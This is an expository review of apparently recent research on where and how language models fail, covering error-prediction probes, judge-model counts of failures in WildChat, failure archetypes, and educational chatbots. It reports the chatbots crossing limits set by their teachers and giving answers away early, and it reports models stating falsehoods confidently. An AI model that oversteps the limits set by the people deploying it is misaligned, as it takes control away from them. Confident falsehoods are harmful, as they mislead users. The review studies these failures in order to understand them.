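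The study ranked models and did not test error rules, but the same problem could affect such rules. A rule might hold on a second benchmark only because both share a peculiarity, such as word problems that always include an irrelevant number. A true rule might fail if the second benchmark has few questions that expose the weakness. A few hundred requests from the people who will use the rule are probably a better test than a second benchmark chosen for convenience.

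### Predicting errors from the question alone

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model's errors could be predicted before it answers, using information that no user has. As a model reads a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a small network on one of four question collections to predict from one layer's numbers whether the model would answer correctly, then tested it on the others.

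For Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUC on a collection the network had never seen was mostly between 0.72 and 0.88 from the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when the network could also read the layer's numbers for the answer. So errors on a new collection are partly predictable from the question. The AUC does not measure whether the network's probabilities were accurate there, and Xiao and colleagues' results suggest they might need adjusting.

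A written rule has much less to work with. It sorts questions into only two groups, so its AUC follows directly from the share of wrong answers it covers, a, and the share of right answers it covers, b:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}$$

The invented rule on linear equations in one variable covered 20% of the wrong answers and 6.25% of the right ones, which gives an AUC of 0.57. A set of rules would reach 0.8 if it covered, for example, 75% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones. None of the experiments on teaching rules came close to showing that people could learn a set that good.

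The comparison slightly understates the value of rules, because a single rule isn't meant to predict every error and can be very useful for the questions it covers. A rule also works for models whose internal numbers are not public, including most of the popular chat assistants. But where a company can read those numbers, an on-screen warning from a detector might catch many more errors than a list of rules the user has to remember.

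### Learning from other models' failures

Older models' results may show where to look for a new model's weaknesses. Saban tested this by leaving out one of his 18 models at a time. He grouped the tasks using the other 17 models' results and predicted in which groups the omitted model would fail more than half the time.

| Method of prediction | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Most similar model | 0.88 |
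| Five most similar models | 0.84 |
| Majority of all the other models | 0.74 |

Some failures don't show in the averages. With the five most similar models, the AUC for Yi-34B was 0.51, no better than guessing. Twelve of the 18 models, including Yi-34B, had results on only three of the six benchmarks, and Saban filled in the missing results with averages. For the six models with complete results, the AUC was between 0.95 and 1.00.

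Even these high figures may be due in large part to a fault in the data. The tasks included 500 questions from MMLU, and Saban's counts imply that all four of the leading models he used to select difficult tasks failed the same 356. GPT-3.5 could answer more than two thirds of MMLU correctly in 2023, so models as recent as GPT-5.4 are unlikely to have all failed 71% of these questions. The same four models also all failed 453 of 500 programming problems from a benchmark called MBPP. A fault in the prompts or the marking seems more likely. If it made all the leading models fail the same tasks, predicting one model's failures from the others' would be easy, but the predictions would provide little information about real weaknesses.

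Saban also does not claim that groups built from small models would work for much stronger ones. He held out only models from the same range of ability, and he cites earlier work in which such predictions got worse for models stronger than those in the records. This is a serious limitation because a new model is usually stronger than the ones before it.

Xiao and colleagues provide better evidence that records carry over between models. They trained a predictor on eight models and tested it on two others. Its AUC for Phi-3-mini was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.877 and 0.876. The predictor's probabilities were also accurate to within 3 points on average, so it carried over better to new models than to a new dataset.

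However, this predictor uses the answer as well as the question, so it may just be detecting wrong answers. When it was given only the question, training on eight models' records still made it about 2 percentage points more accurate than training on one model's record. This small gain suggests that models tend to fail on some of the same questions. Ren and colleagues also found shared weaknesses. The scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B rose and fell together across datasets, with about half of the variation in common.

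An old model's rules are therefore a sensible list of things to test first on a new one. Saban's results suggest that the test could be short, though the doubts about his data apply here too. With 50 tasks spread across his groups, the estimated order of a held-out model's weaknesses had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.34 for 50 random tasks. With 100 tasks, spreading them across the benchmarks instead of his groups worked about as well.

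### How rules go out of date

The GPT-3.5 rules from the MMLU experiments are unsuitable for a 2026 assistant because the error rate on each kind of question has changed. The descriptions in those rules may still be useful for grouping questions.

Newer models are still uneven. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls them "jagged" because they match experts on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a recent example from coding agents that help with AI research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the agents succeeded without human help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished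 models for users. The error ratios (failures per success) are 0.27 and 3.0, so a rule against leaving an agent alone with the second kind of task would be easy to justify.

Such a rule might not last long. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. For the shorter tasks, the error ratio fell from 3.3 to 1.2 in those seven months. If it kept falling by the same proportion, it would drop below 0.5 in about six more months. Two measurements are a weak basis for a forecast, but a rule that takes months to find, check and teach could easily be out of date by the time users learn it.

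People who follow a rule against using the model for certain questions also have little chance to notice when the rule no longer holds, because they don't see the model's answers to those questions. Each rule should therefore include the model's name and the date of the test. Retesting the rules on a new model takes much less work than searching from scratch, since the new model only has to answer questions that already fit a rule. Retesting will show which rules to drop, but it won't find weaknesses that the old model didn't have.

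### Rarer errors need larger samples

As models improve, it takes more questions to find the errors that remain. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model errs twice as often on some group of questions as it does overall. Let p₀ be the overall error rate and p₁ the rate in the group. To have an 80% chance of confirming the difference at the usual 5% limit, she needs about

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.64\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

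questions from the group. If the group makes up 2% of the benchmark, the whole benchmark has to be 50 times as large.

| Overall error rate | Error rate in the group | Questions needed from the group | Questions needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 29 | 1,450 |
| 2% | 4% | 390 | 19,500 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 4,000 | 200,000 |

Each time the error rates fall to a tenth, the number of questions needed rises more than tenfold, because right answers provide very little information about where a model fails. In all three rows, the group contains between 11 and 16 wrong answers on average, and the researcher has to collect many more right ones to get them. MMLU's 14,000 questions would be plenty for the model in the top row but too few for the one in the middle row. These figures assume that she chose the group in advance, and searching through many groups would take even more questions.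 ProbeLLM's targeted questions can find rare failures faster, but they can't replace this count on ordinary questions.

For most purposes, users don't need a rule for a group of prompts with a 4% error rate. A user who avoided the model on those prompts would give up 24 right answers for every wrong one, and would rarely have a more accurate source. But when a mistake would have serious consequences, such as in checking the dose of a drug, a rule could advise the user to check the model's answer against another source instead of avoiding the model.

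Mistakes in the answer key also matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong for 10 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, so good answers to those questions are counted as errors. These ten hardly affect the search when a model has 300 recorded errors, but when it has only 20, they are half of the recorded errors, and the clearest pattern the search finds may be a pattern in the benchmark's mistakes.

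## What counts as an error in open conversation

Coverage, error ratios and holdout checks all need answers marked right or wrong. A benchmark comes with an answer key, but there is no key for "help me word this email to my landlord". Researchers who study real conversations use one of three substitutes: people's votes between two answers, a judge model's verdict, or signs that the user was dissatisfied. None measures quite the same thing as an answer key, and this difference affects the rules derived from them.

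### Votes between two answers

Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, summarise people's votes between pairs of models on Chatbot Arena. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of votes for A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% of the votes.

A lost vote shows that someone preferred the other answer, but the losing answer may still be true. Two equally good models each lose half their comparisons. If a search counted lost votes as errors, both models would have an error ratio of 1 on every topic, twice the usual minimum for a warning, even if everything they wrote was true.

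Zeng and colleagues ran into a worse problem when they applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena. They rated 64 models at every node of the tree and looked for nodes where strong models ranked unexpectedly low. At one such node, described as "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication and engagement across diverse and sensitive contexts", two small open models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1. This would suggest a rule against using GPT-4 for sensitive communication.

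Another possible explanation was the toxicity of the requests. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 19.5% of requests at the node as toxic, compared with 4.7% across Chatbot Arena. The researchers then looked at comparisons between a toxic response and a nontoxic one, which was often a refusal.

| Voters' choice | All of Chatbot Arena | This node |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the toxic response | 50.9% | 86.8% |
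| Preferred it or called a tie | 72.0% | 97.4% |

The strong models lost votes because they declined requests that the weaker ones fulfilled. Someone who wanted help with a letter of condolence, which the strong models would not decline, would gain nothing by switching to a weaker model such as Alpaca.

The sample may have been very small, since the node's percentages are exactly what 33 and 37 out of 38 would give. Toxic requests also may not account for the whole reversal. If voters preferred GPT-4 to a weaker model on 65% of ordinary requests and 5% of toxic ones, GPT-4 would fall behind only if more than a quarter of the requests were toxic. The true share may well be that high, since the moderation tool is known to miss many toxic requests. Ranking the models again without the toxic requests would be a better test.

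### Verdicts from a judge model

A judge model can check hundreds of thousands of conversations for errors, but the number it finds depends heavily on what researchers ask it to count. Three counts of errors in conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats, gave very different results.

Two of the counts come from *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026). In the first version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tagged conversations in which the user's goal was not met. In the revised version, a judge looked for any failure, including inadequacies the user did not point out. The third count comes from *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026), which used the small model GPT-5.4-nano to flag errors in conversations from 2025.

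| Count | Conversations | Marked as failures | Failures per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tchuindjo and colleagues | 507,729 | 2.9% | 0.03 |
| Potts and Sudhof, first version | 168,563 | 18% | 0.21 |
| Potts and Sudhof, revised version | 100,000 | 63% | 1.7 |

Better models in 2025 may explain some of the difference between the first row and the others. But Potts and Sudhof's two counts both use early WildChat conversations, and one gives a failure rate more than three times the other. The average conversation is already far above the minimum ratio of 0.5 by the revised count, while a topic would need more than eleven times the average error rate to reach that minimum by the count in the first row.

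Many answers are also neither fully right nor fully wrong. Potts and Sudhof's first judge had a category for tasks accomplished "with manageable problems". Their examples include a 100-word summary when the user asked for 50 words, and a business analysis with invented citations. A search for errors would miss the invented citations if it counted this category as right, and would treat the long summary as an equally serious error if it counted the category as wrong.

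### Signs of dissatisfaction

The third substitute is the user's reaction, such as a correction, a complaint or a repeated request. It requires no judgement about the answer, but it reveals only the errors that users notice and mention. In Potts and Sudhof's revised count, 79% of failures were invisible, meaning the user did not react to them. 12% were visible, and 9% of the failed conversations contained both kinds.

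The 79% partly reflects how people use chat assistants. In the first version's sample, 63.5% of conversations had only one user message, so those users never responded to the answer. In the revised version, the invisible share fell to 50% in conversations with several user messages, so a search based on complaints would still miss half of the failures there.

The missing errors also differ from the recorded ones. For a second paper, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge how skilfully people used the assistant in about 21,000 WildChat conversations. The most skilled users had failures in 64% of their conversations, and 59% of those were visible. For the least skilled users, the figures were 24% and 12%. Multiplying each pair gives visible failures in 38% of the most skilled users' conversations and 3% of the least skilled users'. The most skilled users'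 failure rate was 2.7 times that of the least skilled, but a count of complaints would make it look 13 times as high.

A search based on complaints would therefore tend to warn against whatever skilled users ask about. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were unusually common in software development, where many users are experts and can test what they get. Suppose a model fails in 20% of conversations about programming and 20% of those about history, and users object to 60% of the programming failures but only 10% of the history failures. The recorded error rates would be 12% and 2%. The resulting rules would warn users about programming but not about history, where they need the warning more because they notice fewer of the mistakes.

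### Eight kinds of invisible failure

Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight types, which they call archetypes, and a conversation can belong to more than one. For the first version of the paper, they also had Claude Opus 4.6 examine about 1,040 failed conversations and decide whether each failure came mainly from a lack of ability, mainly from how the model behaved, or substantially from both. Behaviour includes guessing what an unclear request means instead of asking. The rows don't always add up to 100% because some cases were unclear.

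| Archetype | What happens | Ability | Behaviour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The model states something false with confidence and the user accepts it | 5% | 19% | 76% |
| Silent mismatch | A plausible answer serves a different goal from the user's | 4% | 69% | 27% |
| Drift | The conversation loses touch with what the user wanted | 4% | 67% | 28% |
| Death spiral | The model keeps giving much the same answer | 3% | 63% | 33% |
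| Contradiction unravel | The model reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging it | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| Walkaway | The user leaves without a solution or a complaint | 1% | 79% | 17% |
| Partial recovery | The conversation recovers from a failure, but not fully | 5% | 54% | 39% |
| Mystery failure | The goal is not met and no other type explains why | 5% | 74% | 15% |
| Visible failure, for comparison | The user objects | 20% | 27% | 53% |

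The frequencies of the archetypes are much less certain than their definitions. In the first version, drift was the most common, followed by the confidence trap and the mystery failure, and only 5.9% of failures were walkaways. In the revised version, walkaways, silent mismatches and confidence traps were each more common than visible failures. Walkaways are especially hard to identify because a user who leaves satisfied may also say nothing. When annotators had only the transcript, their agreement on walkaways was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.16).

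Potts and Sudhof checked in two ways whether newer models would fail like this. Claude Opus judged that 94% of the failures it examined would probably persist with a much more capable model. But when the researchers rechecked with four newer models for the revised version, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Opus's forecast was therefore a poor guide to how often such failures would occur. It was a better guide to the kinds of failure, because the archetypes appeared in similar proportions.

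The real improvement may be smaller than these figures. Potts and Sudhof relied on the judge being far more capable than the models that wrote the original answers, and they acknowledge that judging the newest models is harder. A judge may miss a confident mistake that it would have made itself.

### Chatbots with written instructions

Sometimes a document, such as a chatbot's instructions, can partly replace the answer key. For *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,726 conversations with 217 educational chatbots, along with the instructions teachers had written for each one. This let them compare what a chatbot did with what its teacher wanted. They analyzed the 900 conversations that students and other intended users had with 35 of the chatbots, using GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge model to look for 29 kinds of failure.

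| Failure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Skipped or missing steps in the teacher's plan | 53.8% |
| No explanation of the chatbot's role | 33.4% |
| Too much information at once | 27.1% |
| Several questions at once, most left unanswered | 21.1% |
| Crossing a limit set by the teacher | 16.6% |
| Incorrect content | 10.1% |
| Giving the answer away too early | 8.6% |

Counting only false statements would miss most errors in open conversation. For example, a tutoring chatbot that gives correct explanations but never asks the student to attempt the problem would get a perfect score.

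The judge agreed well with people on 45 conversations (kappa 0.85), but the researchers had also used those conversations to refine the definitions of the failures. The percentages also depend heavily on five chatbots, which account for 56% of the conversations. One chatbot gave the answer away too early in about 54% of its 113 conversations, or about 61 of the 77 such cases in the whole study. Someone searching the pooled conversations might attribute this failure to that chatbot's subject, when its instructions could just as easily be the cause.

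### Failures with no marker in the wording

Someone checking conversations for a weakness might want to find every case where a user asked for a certain format and the model abandoned it several turns later. The user and the model may never have mentioned the problem, so there may be no phrase to search for. Tchuindjo and colleagues built a test from such cases. It has 40 queries that each describe one kind of failure, and each query matches about 22 of the 507,729 conversations on average.

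They scored the first ten results of each search from 0 to 1 using NDCG, a measure that gives more weight to correct results near the top. A correct result in first place counts twice as much as one in third.

| Method | Score | Matching conversations among the first 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 0.006 | 0.5% |
| Best embedding model | 0.097 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 searching in four rounds | 0.113 | 14% |
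| GPT-5.2 reading the candidates | 0.431 | 84% |

For the last row, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a few hundred candidates and made sure the correct ones were among them, so this is not a practical search method. The result shows that a model can often recognise these failures once it reads the conversations, while embeddings seldom find them. GPT-5, a related model, wrote the queries and made the final decisions about which conversations matched, which probably helped GPT-5.2. The queries also avoided the wording of the original conversations, so word matching had little chance of finding them.

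This is a problem for methods that look for error regions by embedding users' requests. If a description of the failure doesn't bring these conversations together, a clustering algorithm without one is unlikely to. Tchuindjo and colleagues avoided the problem when they built the test by having a model describe the error in each flagged conversation and then grouping the descriptions, much as ProbeLLM does with single questions.

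### Do rules about topics miss these failures?

Rules that name topics will miss most failures if those failures depend more on how a conversation develops than on its topic. Claude Opus classed 58% of the failures it examined as mainly behavioural, 7% as mainly a lack of ability, and 33% as substantially both. In 79% of the failures, the model answered when it could have asked what the user meant. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), which analyses conversations from WildChat and two other collections, also found that language models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification, and that early misunderstandings predicted later breakdowns.

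However, these findings support the conclusion less strongly than they seem to. Claude Opus examined only failures, and successful conversations may lack clarifying questions just as often. Most WildChat conversations contain a single request, so much of what Potts and Sudhof call interaction happens in the first answer, before the conversation can develop.

Topic also gives some indication of where models fail. For example, drift was unusually common in creative writing and interface design. But none of these papers directly tests this by comparing how much failure rates differ between topics with how much they differ within one topic, say between simple and complicated requests.

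A simple calculation shows how a model could have a serious weakness that no topic rule would capture. Suppose it overlooks each requirement in a request 5% of the time, whatever the subject. The chance that it overlooks at least one of n requirements is

$$1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

| Requirements in the request | Chance of missing at least one | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.29 |
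| 8 | 34% | 0.51 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.8 |

If travel and legal requests have the same mix of lengths, both topics will have the same error rate, and a search by topic will find nothing. If legal requests tend to be longer, the search may produce a rule against legal questions. That rule would warn users off short legal questions, which the model handles well, and fail to warn them about long travel plans. A better rule would be "Give the model no more than seven requirements at a time," which users could apply before asking.

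Rules based on topic probably miss many failures in chat. But some relevant properties, such as length or ambiguity, are already present in the request, so it isn't always necessary to wait and see how the conversation goes. A search can find these properties only if its descriptions cover the form of a request as well as its subject.

### Rules about what to check

Other behavioural rules, like most of ErrorMap's categories, are useful only after the model has answered. Examples are "check that every instruction was followed" and "check that the answer is about what you asked". These rules have some advantages over rules about topics. A user can remember two or three of them, they apply to any subject, and she doesn't have to decide whether her question falls inside a region. They may also last longer, since the four newer models failed less often but in similar ways.

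Following such a rule doesn't make her give up any right answers, but checking takes time. Let p be the failure rate, d the share of failures that the check catches, L the time lost to an undetected failure, and c the time the check takes. The check is worthwhile if

$$p\,d\,L > c$$

Suppose an undetected failure wastes 15 minutes and the check catches 80% of failures. The check then saves an average of 5 minutes per conversation at a failure rate of 41.7%, and 1.2 minutes at 10%. If the check takes one minute, it is barely worthwhile at 10% and not worthwhile at 5%. The rule would still be true for a better model, but it would be worth following only when a failure mattered more.

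It is still unclear whether people can learn to check well. In Potts and Sudhof's study of skill, the most skilled users questioned and refined the model's answers in 93% of their conversations, while the least skilled did so in under 1%. More skilled users were also more successful, after controlling for conversation length and task difficulty. But nobody had trained these users, and skill and success were rated from the same conversations, though by different judge models. People may also push back more when they already know the subject.

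Checking also works much better for some failures than for others. A user who asked for 50 words can count them, and she can usually tell whether the answer serves her purpose. A confidence trap is harder to catch because the answer looks right, and she would need another source to find out that it's wrong. A topic rule could still help her decide which answers to look up. The students in EduWild could hardly notice a skipped step in a plan they had probably never seen.

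In such cases it may be better to give the rule to the model. Liu and colleagues wrote additional instructions aimed at six common failures, including incorrect content and skipped steps, and had 200 college students try ten of the chatbots, half of them with the additions. Incorrect content fell from 10.3% of conversations to 2.1%, and unanswered strings of questions fell from 27.7% to 1.1%. Skipped steps still occurred in 32.2% of conversations, down from 43.9%. The chatbots gave answers away too early more often, in 9.8% of conversations compared with 6.0%, though that difference could be due to chance.
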